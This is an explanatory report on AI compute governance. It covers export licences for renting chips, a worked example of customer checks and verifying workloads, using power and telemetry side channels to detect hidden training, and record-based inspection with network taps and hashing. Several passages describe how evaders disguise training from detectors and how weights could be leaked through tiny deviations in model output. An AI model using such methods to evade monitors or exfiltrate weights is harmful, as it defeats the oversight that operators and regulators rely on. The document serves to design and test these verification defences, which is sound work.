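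The approvals for China included Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security also sorts customers by purpose. In guidance from May 2025, it warned that supplying chips may require a licence if the supplier knows the chips will be used to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence on behalf of a company from a listed country. Sorting by purpose can catch small jobs that a size limit would miss, but only if the supplier learns what the jobs are for.

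The Gulf agreements place obligations on particular users beyond the ordinary export rules. Such an agreement could also reserve part of a campus for a separate operator. A US cloud company might control the logins, job scheduling and records while a local company owned the building. The local company's staff would have no accounts on the machines, but they or the host government could still enter the building or cut the power. The operator would need locked enclosures and its own guards as well as its own software.

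Lawyers disagree about what the 2023 rule meant for companies that rented chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but appeared free to rent them in other countries. The bureau now maintains that the rule always covered chips exported to a data centre where a company from a listed country had remote use of more than 50% of the computing power. It advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past arrangements contestable.

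The bureau's authority over remote access is also uncertain. WilmerHale quotes the bureau's earlier advice that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed a new law. If a court agreed that the bureau lacked this authority, the duties on data-centre operators would probably be at greater risk than the controls on shipping the chips.

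Chip suppliers can also set limits. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that Nvidia will no longer sell AI chips to buyers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms. This test can conflict with the government's limit of about 750 H100s. A company with 10,000 H100s that rents 4,000 to Chinese customers passes Nvidia's test but provides more than five times the government's limit. One that rents out 600 of its 1,000 chips to them fails Nvidia's test but stays below the government's limit. A drafter concerned about large training runs should use a fixed amount, because it limits how much those customers can compute, whereas a percentage limits how far a business depends on them.

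### A foreign customer asks for 2,000 chips

Suppose an Irish company asks to rent 2,000 H100s from a Finnish operator for a year. The company says it will use them to serve a translation model. The operator already owns the chips, and a separation rule forbids large training runs in the cluster that houses them.

The operator first has to establish who owns the customer. The chips have a total processing performance of about 31.6 million, more than two and a half times the US limit, so the deal needs a licence if the customer's ultimate parent is in a listed country. For a rental of this size, the operator needs more evidence than a name and a credit card. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky customers, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on the people who ultimately own or control a company.

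The operator must also check who will benefit from the work. Holland & Knight explains that the US rule also covers an otherwise acceptable customer that trains models for a company from a listed country or provides models to one. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) advises checking for intermediaries and for capacity spread across connected sites.

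If the ownership is in order, the deal needs no licence under this rule. The operator still has to consider the separation rule, and the size of the rental does not settle that. At half their 16-bit speed, 2,000 H100s could reach 10²³ FLOP in 28 hours and 10²⁵ in 116 days. The customer should therefore declare:

- its legal name, ultimate parent and source of payment
- the model it will run, and whether it will train or only serve it
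- the expected number of chips in use at different times of day
- any subtenants, connected sites and companies for which it does the work
- a named person who must report changes within a fixed time

Different checks would apply if the operator had to import new chips, because the exporter would need records of the operator's own customer checks. WilmerHale says the rule would presume that the exporter knew of a violation if the operator refused to provide enough information. National Law Review describes the refusal more mildly, as a red flag that the exporter must resolve before going ahead. An exporter that ships without a licence must also tell the operator that a later change of use may require one.

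The destination also matters, since a shipment of the same chips to Malaysia would need a licence whatever the customer planned to do with them. An exception applies if the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, but the supplier must then report monthly on the companies involved and their parents, the destination, and the type and number of chips.

Once the customer has moved in, several things could change without any chip leaving the hall.

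| Change | New duty | Evidence | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company buys the customer | Export licence | Company registers, new directors, a new payer | Control through a private agreement |
| The customer sublets 1,000 chips to a Chinese firm | Export licence, since these chips alone exceed the limit | New user accounts, payments and login locations | A subtenant with a false identity |
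| The customer begins to train a large model | Suspension under the separation rule | More traffic between servers, fewer requests from users | Training made to look like ordinary service |
| The customer starts to supply its model to a Chinese firm | Export licence | Contracts, invoices and accounts | Nearly everything, if the auditor sees only the machines |

The Bureau of Industry and Security treats a switch to a restricted use as a transfer, so the operator would need a licence in three of these cases even though it shipped nothing. Training by an Irish-owned company for its own purposes would break only the separation rule.

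After six months, an auditor might compare the declaration with the bills and find that all 2,000 chips are busy day and night. That is unusual for a service with human users, since most of them sleep at similar times, but the customer may be translating archives overnight. The auditor should ask for the overnight requests and check whether their number matches the load. If it doesn't and the customer cannot explain why, the operator can restrict the chips while the auditor investigates. The auditor should also interview the operator's staff and look up the customer's current owners, because the customer may have been sold since the original identity check.

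The operator has a financial reason to ignore a violation. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the rental brings in $35 million a year. According to Mondaq, the maximum civil penalty for an export violation is about $370,000 or twice the value of the violation, whichever is greater. If the authorities value the violation at a year's rent, the fine could reach $70 million. An operator with a 30% profit margin would then lose money on average if its chance of paying the full fine exceeded 15%. A fine of $370,000 would be only 4% of the profit, too little to deter the operator. The threat of losing access to US chips may be a stronger deterrent, since an operator cannot easily stay in business without them.

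Investigations can be slow. The Korea Times reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that provides computing power to Chinese companies, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. US agents and the Singapore police made on-site checks, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation, which was still under way in November 2026. The Irish customer could finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in less than four months, so the operator must be able to suspend a workload long before anyone can prove a crime.

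### One project or several operators

Some proposals would instead bring the most advanced AI work together in one project. In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the US government should do this, but sets out how to make such a project safer. Congress would give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or block the training of new models. Teams would report at regular intervals, each time computation increased by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed capability. Both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. One group would estimate the risks and a separate group would manage them.

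A centralised project can adopt a single security standard, pause without needing competitors to agree, and pass on warnings quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the example of a US government system that, in its first year, cut the time urgent intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. She also cites a RAND report that found that protecting model weights from determined states may be impossible without government help.

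How far dispersal affects the risk of theft depends on what each operator holds. Suppose each has a 5% chance of a serious theft in a given year. If five operators hold equally dangerous models, the chance that a thief gets at least one of them is:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

Centralising the work would lower the chance of any theft in a given year to 5% if the single project were no more attractive a target. But if the five operators hold different parts of the work, a single theft exposes only one part, and the chance of losing all five in the same year is about 3 in 10 million if the thefts are independent. A flaw in software that all five use could raise that chance close to the chance of a theft from one operator, so a shared supplier can undo much of the benefit of dividing the work.

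More seriously, centralisation reduces competition and concentrates political power. The government could use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train an advanced model, though Hastings-Woodhouse notes that lawyers dispute whether this is feasible. Customers would then depend on one source for the most capable systems, and rival researchers would have no comparable model for checking that source's claims. She says the project should plan for internal power grabs, among other emergencies. A board can resist a power grab only if the project's leaders cannot replace its members or ignore its decisions.

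Spreading workloads across operators does not guarantee competition. Cloud computing is already concentrated, and large companies can afford thorough customer checks more easily than small ones can. Heim and colleagues expect their proposal to have only a limited effect on competition, because it targets workloads that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. A rule that made every developer use several independent operators would affect more of the market, and might leave small cloud companies with only the customers it exempts. Competition also gives developers a reason to hurry. A single national project would remove that reason within a country, but not between countries.

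For most separation rules, several operators under one regulator seem better than a single project. The regulator can set common standards and order a pause, while the operators keep separate staff and records. A single project makes more sense for the few models whose theft would be catastrophic, because fewer organisations would then hold copies. Even then, the project should not be the only one to check that it keeps its workloads apart. An outside organisation could hold the access logs and one of the keys needed to move a restricted model, so that the project's leaders could not waive the rule on their own.

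## Identifying a workload from its physical traces

An operator normally cannot read its tenants' code, but it can count the chips and hours they use and measure what their workloads do to the hardware. The patterns in a chip's current draw, memory use and data exchange depend on the job. In published experiments, these patterns are usually enough to distinguish training from inference without access to the model or its data. But the experiments are small, and error rates that seem low in a laboratory produce many false alarms across thousands of chips.

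### How training differs from inference

Training and inference both run a forward pass, but training adds a backward pass and a weight update. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that the update is the most recognisable part. During the update, the chip probably spends most of its time moving numbers to and from memory, so its power draw dips briefly before the next step begins.

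Training also takes up more memory. When many chips train one model, they pause to exchange results, and these pauses show up in the power draw of the whole cluster. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a cycle of high and low power that repeats about once a second. A chatbot service doesn't have this steady rhythm, because requests keep joining and leaving the batch that the chips are processing.

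A workload's rhythm matters because averages can mislead. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) measured the ratio of arithmetic to data moved from memory for 286 inference setups on an H100. In 101 of them (35%), the ratio fell within the range for training. Reading a long prompt can look almost exactly like training by this measure because the chip processes many tokens together in both.

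### Energy per token

Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy use is the one trace an evader cannot remove. They reason that the backward pass makes training use three times as much energy as inference on the same number of tokens, and that an evader can avoid this extra use only by not training. They expect energy to become more important for detection as evaders learn to hide other signs.

The difference is per token, however, and an electricity meter does not count tokens. For a model of 10 billion weights:

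training on 1 trillion tokens: 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP

inference on 3 trillion tokens: 2 × 10¹⁰ × 3 × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP

A verifier who knows only the total cannot tell which of the two happened. The operator can declare how many tokens it processed, but a dishonest operator would declare a number that fits the electricity bill. Independent records are scarce. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern inference, found no vendor that offers energy accounting for individual requests.

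Network traffic provides a rough check. Three trillion tokens of replies, at 4 bytes each, come to 12 TB. A meter on the site's outside connections would show whether close to that amount left the site. The meter would miss prompts that produced short replies, and any reasoning that the model generated but did not send to the user.

The factor of three also covers only arithmetic. Reloading the weights from memory during a reply takes energy too, so each generated token probably takes more energy than the arithmetic alone would. The real gap between training and inference therefore depends on how the operator runs the service.

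The best detectors do not rely much on total energy. Rahman and Tajdari added a measure of cumulative energy partway through their study, but the stage of their final system that separates training from inference uses the rhythm and shape of the readings over time, not absolute levels of power and memory use. The probe that Gargiulo and Kulp used measures only changes in current, not a steady current. The energy argument is more helpful for estimating how much hiding training would burden an evader, because one who mixes training with inference to disguise it must either use more energy or train less.

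### Readings that the chip reports

AI chips already report their temperature, power draw and memory use, and researchers have used these readings, called telemetry, to identify workloads for years. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) released records of 3,430 labelled jobs from a university cluster and invited others to classify them. The paper's own best method was right 93% of the time, and *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (2022) raised this to over 95%. However, all the jobs were training runs, and the task was to recognise which of 26 kinds of neural network each one used. These results are therefore weak evidence of whether telemetry can separate training from inference, or identify workloads that users try to hide.

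Rahman and Tajdari tested both. They took nine readings every second: how busy the chip and its memory were, the amount of memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and data sent and received over the link to the rest of the server. Their 1,404 runs used about 117 chip-hours on nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a data-centre chip newer than the H100. Of the runs, 867 were training (421 of them disguised), 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining.

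The detector was a random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees. It classified 98.2% of 30-second recordings correctly, catching 98.9% of the recordings of training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of the others as training. With five-second recordings, accuracy was still 98.15%. When the detector was trained on eight chip models and tested on a ninth, it was at least 99.4% accurate on undisguised work.

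The researchers then ran five rounds in which they invented new disguises, measured how well the detector performed against them, and retrained it on the results. They produced 20 families of disguise in all. The table shows how often the detector recognised training workloads before it was retrained on any disguises, and after it was retrained on disguises other than the one being tested.

| Type of disguise | Before seeing any disguise | After learning from others |
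|---|---|---|
| Changing how busy the chip looks | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| Saving memory or imitating other programs | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| Presenting training as inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| Combinations on one chip | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| Spreading the work over several chips | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
| Designed with knowledge of the detector | Not tested | 43–87% |

Across all rows but the last, the detector recognised an average of 95.2% of training in disguises it had not seen. Once it had examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the defender has the advantage, which holds as long as the defender gets those examples. In the study, the same people designed the disguises and retrained the detector, whereas a real verifier might never learn that a disguise had worked.

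The multi-chip results are the most encouraging, because large models need many chips. Chips that train together exchange data in recognisable patterns, and an evader has to hide these patterns on every chip at once. But the study used single servers with at most eight chips, and trained models of up to 70 billion weights. The researchers expect training to remain distinctive on large clusters, where the links between servers work differently, but they tested neither this nor a service with many simultaneous users. Their evaders also could not rewrite the low-level programs that control the chip's arithmetic.

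All of these figures assume that the telemetry has not been falsified. That assumption is reasonable when a cloud company monitors a tenant, because the tenant does not control the software that reads the chip. When the operator is under suspicion, it can report readings from a permitted workload instead, so the verifier needs tamper-resistant chips or its own measuring instrument.

An outside instrument can detect work that a chip's own readings leave out. In a small side experiment, Rahman and Tajdari connected a desktop computer to an ordinary smart plug and compared the plug's readings with the chip's. During normal AI and scientific work, the rest of the computer drew about 68 to 80 watts. Some disguises raised this to between 180 and 230 watts by giving the computer's ordinary processor a lot of extra work.

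### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. The probe belongs to the verifier, so the operator cannot falsify its readings with software. A physical trace that an outside instrument can measure, such as this current, is called a physical side channel.

The researchers made 930 genuine recordings of five seconds each, covering 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights and 25 other workloads, including an idle chip. Their detector separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even on models that were not in its training data. The probe took about 10 million samples a second, but accuracy was still about 95% when they kept only one sample in 256, so a much cheaper instrument might be good enough.

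Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four disguises, using another 680 recordings. A detector trained on three of the disguises recognised the fourth at least 99% of the time, with one exception. When the fourth disguise mixed a small amount of LoRA fine-tuning with inference, the detector recognised it only 48% to 88% of the time. The weight update took up about 1% of the recording, too little to affect figures calculated over the full five seconds. The researchers therefore added a rule to detect the short dip in power during an update, which raised detection to at least 98%. They chose the rule's threshold so that it caused no new false alarms on their own recordings, but it caused some on recordings they had set aside.

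The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary fine-tuning of the same model. If the night customer's run slowed by as much, it would pass 10²⁴ FLOP between the 33rd and 76th nights instead of on the 24th. That gives a verifier more time, but a determined customer might accept the delay. The hardest disguise to detect also limits what the customer can change in the model, since LoRA trains only a small number of added weights.

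The inference recordings contain only prompt reading, not reply generation. This makes the test hard in one way, because the chip processed the same amount of text at once in both kinds of work. But generating replies is a large part of what a chatbot service does, and the detector was never exposed to it.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, included reply generation. He recorded the chip's permitted work and flagged anything that differed from it, instead of building a detector to recognize training. This suits a separation rule well because the verifier needs to know only what a serving chip should be doing and does not have to anticipate every way of disguising prohibited work.

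Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on an H200 with the same type of probe. His monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, some only five seconds long, and typically raised the alarm after three seconds. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The model had only 168 million weights, and he did not test an operator who adjusted the disguise to evade the monitor.

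This method depends on the original recording. When Kimpson left idle time out of it, the monitor sounded an alarm during almost all idle time, so an inspector would quickly notice the mistake. Contamination is more dangerous, because if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can accept training as normal and not sound an alarm. In one test, adding just 18 five-second samples of training to 340 samples of permitted work made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely. Inspectors should therefore control the software on the chip while they record. They should also run some known training afterwards to check that the monitor responds, although this check would not have exposed the contamination in that test.

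A probe also needs physical access to the chip and measures only that chip. A verifier with 10,000 chips to monitor would need 10,000 probes, or would have to choose a sample that the operator could not predict.

### A meter for the whole building

Kimpson and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring a whole data centre's power supply. Their method searches for the regular cycle of a large training run and follows that cycle as it speeds up or slows down. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute periods. The meter needs only two readings a second, a rate several million times slower than that of the probe on the H200.

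They then simulated eight ways of hiding the cycle. Only extreme changes in the amount of work from one step to the next hid training from the method, in up to 73% of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The changes did not slow the chips down, but they made learning less efficient. In small training experiments, reaching the same result took 93% to 267% more computation. Under a rule that limits computation, this extra work would count towards the limit.

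No one has yet tested the method on a real data centre. The simulation mostly assumed that power supplies and storage pass fluctuations on unchanged, but equipment that smooths the load could weaken the signal. In the simulation, one main job used 90% of the power available to the workloads, so it did not test whether the meter could detect a small training run in a data centre that mostly serves chatbots. The meter detects a regular cycle, so other workloads with a similar cycle also trigger it.

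### Tests for machines that no one trusts

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for verifiers who cannot trust the chip's readings or the server around it, and cannot install a probe. The verifier sends the chip problems to solve and times the answers, which arrive late if another workload is using the chip. The researchers confirmed this with several kinds of problem on an H100 and an older Nvidia T4.

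In one practical test, the verifier fills 60 GB of an H100's fast memory with random data and sends queries, at unpredictable times, that the chip can answer only by reading those data. If the operator has moved the data to the server's ordinary memory to make room for another workload, the answer takes over 350 milliseconds longer. The test detected a language model with 72 billion weights from this delay, because the model left too little room for the data in fast memory.

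The test could also limit the size of the model an operator can train on each chip. An H100 has 80 GB of fast memory, so an operator that keeps the verifier's 60 GB of data in place has only 20 GB left. At 8 bytes per weight, that is enough to train about 2.5 billion weights, although the operator could split a larger model across many chips.

These measurements show whether a chip is busy or its memory is full, which would help a verifier check a claim that certain chips are idle. Monfared and colleagues ran the tests only beside inference workloads, so they have not shown that the measurements can separate training from inference. The paper gives no error rates. The method also accepts answers from any chip of the same model, so a verifier could not be sure which H100 had produced them.

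### Reinforcement learning

None of these experiments included reinforcement learning. Rahman and Tajdari list supervised training, training across several chips and LoRA. Gargiulo and Kulp list full fine-tuning, LoRA and a variant that updates the weights less often. Kimpson also used full fine-tuning and LoRA, and the simulated data centre ran conventional training and fine-tuning.

This is a serious gap, because reinforcement learning can spend most of its time generating attempts. If the same chips generate the attempts and update the weights, a continuous monitor should have a good chance of detecting the updates, but one that takes a five-second sample once an hour could easily miss them.

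If separate chips generate the attempts, those chips never perform a backward pass. A detector would correctly label their work as inference, but the model clause counts it as training. The generating chips receive new weights at intervals, and the regular bursts of incoming data might reveal their role, but the experiments did not test for this. Ansari warns that the traces of training and inference may also become more alike in general.

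### From accuracy to alarms

Suppose a verifier applies the detector from Rahman and Tajdari to 10,000 chips, of which 100 are training a model. One 30-second reading from each chip gives:

true alarms: 100 × 0.989 ≈ 99

false alarms: 9,900 × 0.0306 ≈ 303

Only about a quarter of the alarms in the verifier's cluster are correct, compared with 97% in the study, where over 60% of the runs were training. The detector's error rates are the same in both cases, but chips that aren't training greatly outnumber those that are in the verifier's cluster. If the verifier took a new reading every 30 seconds and followed up every alarm, it would face over 870,000 false alarms a day.

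A stricter threshold would reduce this number but miss more training. Taking repeated readings often works better. Kimpson's monitor, for example, raises an alarm only when it flags three out of five consecutive readings. The table applies similar rules to the 10,000 chips. The second column assumes ordinary training, and the third assumes that all 100 training chips use a disguise that the detector recognises 43% of the time. Both assume that errors in successive readings are independent.

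| Flagged readings needed | Training chips found | Disguised chips found | False alarms if errors are independent | False alarms if half of them always recur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 99 | 43 | 303 | 303 |
| 2 of 2 | 98 | 18 | 9 | 154 |
| 3 of 5 | 100 | 37 | 3 | 152 |

If errors are independent, the three-out-of-five rule almost eliminates false alarms. But errors often have a lasting cause. For example, a service that reads long prompts in large batches may look like training all day, so further readings will give the same wrong result. The last column assumes that half of the original false alarms come from such workloads. About 150 of them then remain under either rule, however many readings the verifier takes.

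How strongly the readings are correlated is unknown, but the experiments suggest that it matters. Kimpson's five-second readings start one second apart, so neighbouring readings share most of their data. In the simulated data centre, the most effective disguise left at least 27% of five-minute periods detectable. If those periods were independent, a day of 288 readings would contain about 78 alarms, compared with about three for an innocent workload, and the verifier would hardly ever miss a run. In fact, the method missed up to 13% of runs, probably because some are hard to detect throughout the day.

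False alarms also increase with the number of monitored units. One false alarm every 8.8 hours is easy to handle for one chip, but 10,000 chips at the same rate would produce about 1,100 an hour. A building meter with a 1% error rate on each five-minute reading would produce about three a day for the whole site.

The verifier can reduce its work by grouping alarms by job. If 150 chips run the same unusual service, one investigation can clear them all. Grouping also helps the verifier find large training runs, since a run on 100 chips gives the detector 100 chances to flag it. The verifier should use its own measurements and the operator's network layout to define the groups, because a dishonest operator could split one run into many jobs that look separate.

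A correct alarm does not prove a violation either. The 100 chips might be running small fine-tuning jobs that the rule allows. The model clause requires the operator to suspend any workload the verifier cannot classify, so applying it to every alarm would shut down hundreds of chips doing permitted work. A better procedure would give the operator a short deadline to explain an alarm. Meanwhile, the verifier could check network records or rerun part of the workload, and order a suspension only if the explanation failed.

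### Capabilities and content

Even a detector that always recognized training would not identify the capability involved, because, like the throttles for language models, it would respond to the pattern of a computation and not to the subject that a model learns or answers questions about.

Traces can reveal more than whether a workload is training or inference. The Supercloud records were enough to distinguish 26 kinds of neural network. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical side channels to recover a model's design and weights, and others that reconstructed users' text from a mixture-of-experts model's choice of experts. A verifier might one day use similar methods to recognise a particular banned model. But an instrument that could do this might also let an inspector steal the model or read customers' conversations. Operators accept telemetry more easily because it does not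 expose models or conversations in this way.

A trace from a single chip also does not show how large a training run is, and neither does an operation meter on a single chip. The verifier would need records of the connections between chips as well as traces to check a rule about size, and it would have to test the model itself to check a rule about a capability such as virology.

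## Checking declared workloads against records

Physical traces may show that 1,500 chips are probably training a model, but not which model it is or what data and code went into it. A verifier who needs those details has to ask the operator to declare them and then check whether the declaration is true. Rules that name a model or forbid a use depend on such declarations.

Baker and colleagues distinguish four ways to break a rule. An operator can misdescribe a workload, describe a forbidden one truthfully and hope nobody notices, leave one out of the records of a known cluster, or run it on a cluster nobody knows about. Each needs its own check, and a dishonest operator will choose the violation with the weakest check. Records can expose the first three, but hidden clusters have to be found by other means.

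### One inspection, step by step

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, MIRI researcher Cankaya proposes an inspection procedure for rival states that a national regulator could also use. Suppose the operator in the example has split its chips into a training cluster and a serving cluster, and the verifier wants to know whether the serving cluster ran only the approved chatbot.

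1. The operator declares which models, code and data the cluster uses. It also keeps a manifest, a list that matches the cluster's traffic to particular jobs.
2. Network taps copy the data on every cable between the cluster and the outside. For each group of data packets, a tap calculates a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the contents.
3. The taps send the hashes to the verifier. The data themselves stay in the operator's building.
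4. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the operator must produce the data behind them.
5. Computers in a sealed room on the site recalculate the hashes. They then run the declared model on the recorded prompt and compare its reply with the recorded one.
6. The same computers check whether the workload was allowed, for instance whether the model is on the approved list, and send out a short verdict.
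7. The verifier adds up the declared workloads and compares the total with what the chips could have done.

Changing a single character in the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work back from a hash to the data. The verifier therefore learns nothing about users' conversations from the hashes, but the operator cannot rewrite a record after the verifier picks it. The verifier can also recheck old hashes with better software, so a dishonest operator has to get past future tests as well as present ones.

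In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) assume that a busy chip generates 2,000 tokens a second and that the format in which chatbots send replies adds about 200 bytes to each token. At that rate, the operator of 2,000 chips would have to store about 70 TB a day. The researchers consider storage on this scale a negligible part of a data centre's cost.

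An operator that cannot produce data matching a hash fails the inspection. A reply that differs from the recorded one is harder to interpret, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault.

### Where to put the taps

Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps on a data centre's outside links would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price. Taps that sample the traffic between its chips would cost roughly 0.2% to 1.5%. The outside links carry prompts, replies and commands, which show what a workload is for. The links between chips carry far more data, mostly gradients and other intermediate numbers. Baker and colleagues estimate that a tap storing everything on these links would fill a 1 TB disk in ten seconds or less.

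Taps on the outside links are cheap but not enough for most separation rules. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that these taps make it hard to get a secret workload's results out but do not directly prevent the workload. A training run and a chatbot in the same building could also exchange data without using those links, so the taps should sit on whatever boundary the rule sets. For a serving cluster, that could be the edge of each pod, on the same cables as a traffic cap. They consider pods of a few hundred chips suitable because the heaviest traffic stays inside them. A large training run needs a boundary around the whole run, or taps on the inside links, which cost more.

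### How many records to check

If a fraction *f* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

| Share of records that are false | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The number of checks a verifier needs hardly depends on the total number of records, as long as it checks only a small part of them. About 300 checks work as well for a billion records as for a million.

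One false record can be enough to prove a breach, so the verifier does not need to reconstruct the rest of the forbidden run. The operator commits to its records before it knows which ones the verifier will pick, so it cannot replace a false record afterward. Cankaya adds that a cheater who wants to stay in an agreement has to avoid detection every time. If the penalty is ten times the gain, any chance of detection above 10% is a deterrent. When 1% of records are false, 11 checks are enough to pass that threshold.

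The formula is misleading when records differ greatly in size. Suppose the operator of the undivided cluster declares one night of the forbidden training run as a single weather simulation, among 100,000 jobs that day. The verifier would need to check 95,000 jobs for a 95% chance of picking that one. But the run used 1,500 chips for eight hours, a quarter of the day's 48,000 chip-hours. If the verifier instead picks chip-hours at random and checks whatever job was running, 11 checks are enough for the same chance.

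The formula also assumes that every check of a false record exposes it. If re-execution catches only half of the false records it examines, the verifier needs 598 checks instead of 299. Checking records cannot find a job that has no record, so the verifier must also account for the chips' time.

### When the second run differs from the first

Computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can affect its result. A machine that keeps seven digits calculates (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 as 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 as 1. AI chips add up thousands of numbers in an order that can depend on the type of chip and the other requests it is processing. A tiny difference in the result can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the reply then differs too. *DiFR* (2025) cites an experiment in which a model always chose the most likely token,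 yet gave 80 different replies when it answered the same prompt 1,000 times.

Comparing whole replies would produce many false accusations, so *DiFR* compares them token by token. The verifier uses the same random seed, the number from which the software derives its random choices, and calculates how plausible each recorded token is given the text before it. An accurate record should deviate only slightly, whereas a different model or a false setting should cause larger or more frequent deviations. Such faults affect many replies, so checking a random sample can reveal them.

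A dishonest operator could also exploit a tolerance by choosing small deviations that encode a model's weights in ordinary-looking replies. This matters if a rule confines that model to one cluster. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) set its tolerance so that it wrongly flagged 0.01% of honest output from a model with 30 billion weights. At that setting, less than 0.5% of the information in the output could be smuggled data, so stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

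Larger clusters leak data faster. Cankaya and colleagues convert this result to about 0.1 bits per token and calculate that 200,000 busy chips could still leak 1 TB in under three days. The same calculation gives about 230 days for the 2,000 chips in the example.

Repeated checks will also eventually raise a false alarm, even if each has a very low error rate. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) addresses this by accumulating evidence across replies, so the verifier can check after every reply and still keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level. The method quickly caught every attacker who ignored the agreed seed. Some who took the seed into account and leaked only a few hundredths of a bit per token escaped detection for 250 replies. At 0.03 bits per token, an attacker can leak a 256-bit encryption key in about 8,500 tokens, so the method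 protects a large model's weights much better than it protects the key that decrypts them.

Engineers can also try to eliminate the differences. Baker and colleagues recommend recording the random seeds, re-running whole batches of requests and using whole-number arithmetic, which involves less rounding. Cankaya and colleagues report that DeepSeek has published software that gives the same result whatever else is in the batch, supposedly with little loss of speed. If the operator also logs its software versions and how it divided the work among chips, a verifier with the same type of chip could demand an exact match. A drafter should probably ask for these logs even if the rule allows small differences at first, because nobody can recreate them later.

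Training takes longer to check. The operator saves checkpoints (copies of the weights) at intervals, and the verifier repeats the training between two neighbouring checkpoints. A dishonest operator might join pieces of different runs, or submit "training" code that overwrites the weights with numbers prepared earlier. Random starting weights and a random order of training data make such forgeries harder. A model should also have memorised its most recent training data best, and the verifier can test for this.

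Baker and colleagues caution that researchers have done only limited testing of these defences, and that it is unclear which combination would be enough. Random ordering does not work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates its training data during training.

### Accounting for the chips' time

To detect unrecorded jobs, Baker and colleagues propose estimating how much chip time the declared work should have taken:

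chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × best plausible share of the peak)

Suppose an operator keeps 2,000 H100s busy for a week, or 336,000 chip-hours, and declares 4.84 × 10²³ FLOP. If the verifier assumes that such work can reach 50% of the chips' 16-bit peak, the declared work accounts for about 269,000 chip-hours. The other 67,000 would be enough for a hidden run of 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is over the limit in the model clause.

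But an honest operator would leave the same gap if its chips had worked at 40% of their peak. Baker and colleagues report that real workloads range from below 1% to around 90% of peak, depending on the work and how well engineers have tuned it. The verifier could narrow the range by helping the operator reach the expected efficiency, or by comparing the chips' power draw with the pattern that the declared work should produce. It must also look for padding, such as one job declared twice, which would account for chip time that the job never used.

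Baker and colleagues conclude that outside measurements are most useful when a small undeclared share of the computing would do little harm. The measurements are therefore poorly suited to checking compliance with a rule against fine-tuning a dangerous model, because fine-tuning needs only a small share.

Chips are easier to check when they change jobs. Cankaya describes a test like the one by Monfared and colleagues, except that random data fills all of a machine's memory and disks, so that nothing else can remain there. This takes tens of minutes for a pod's working memory and hours for its disks. If the operator moved chips from the training cluster to the serving cluster, the verifier could use this test to confirm that no weights were moved with them.

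### Equipment that only one side trusts

The verifier would not trust hashes from the operator's equipment, and the operator would not want the verifier's equipment to see its data without supervision. A chip that both sides trusted would solve the problem, but Cankaya considers such a chip nearly impossible between rival states. Researchers have shown that someone at the factory can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuits. Cankaya adds that nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

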